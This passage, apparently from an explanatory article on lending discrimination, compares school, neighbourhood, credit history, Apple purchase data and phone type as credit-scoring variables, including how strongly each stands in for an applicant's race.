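| School | Plausible, but no public figures from Upstart or Earnest | Very strong for some schools | Fairly easy if the lender knows the applicant's own income and credit history |
| Neighbourhood, in pricing guaranteed mortgages | Not a justification, since the lender doesn't bear the default risk | Strong enough that lenders use addresses to estimate race | Easy, because the lender can price by the grid |
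| Credit history | Strong | Strong for race | Hard |
| Apple purchase history | None that improved Goldman Sachs's decisions | Unknown | Easy, since the bank simply stopped using it |
| iPhone or Android | Modest in the German and Indian data | Probably weak to moderate for race, strong for income | Easy for applicants with full credit files, less certain for others |

The type of phone an applicant has is much weaker evidence of race than attendance at some schools. A lender that learns an applicant went to Howard can be fairly sure that the applicant is Black. In the Ipsos poll, Android phones were only somewhat less common among White people than among everyone else. But nearly all applicants have a phone and few went to Howard, so a device variable can change many more people's scores, each by a small amount.

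Critics of school data also object that lenders who use it judge applicants by their classmates' behaviour. A phone is the applicant's own, but the lender still judges the risk of lending to its owner by how other owners repaid. Applicants can buy or borrow another phone more easily than they can change where they studied, so a device variable is a less permanent burden on them, but also easier for them to manipulate.

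Device data is hardest to replace for unscorable applicants, because the lender has little other information about them. The gap in default rates between unscorable Android and iPhone users at the German furniture shop would be useful to a lender if it held elsewhere. Goldman Sachs had a similar group of applicants and more detailed records of their Apple purchases, but found that the data did not help.
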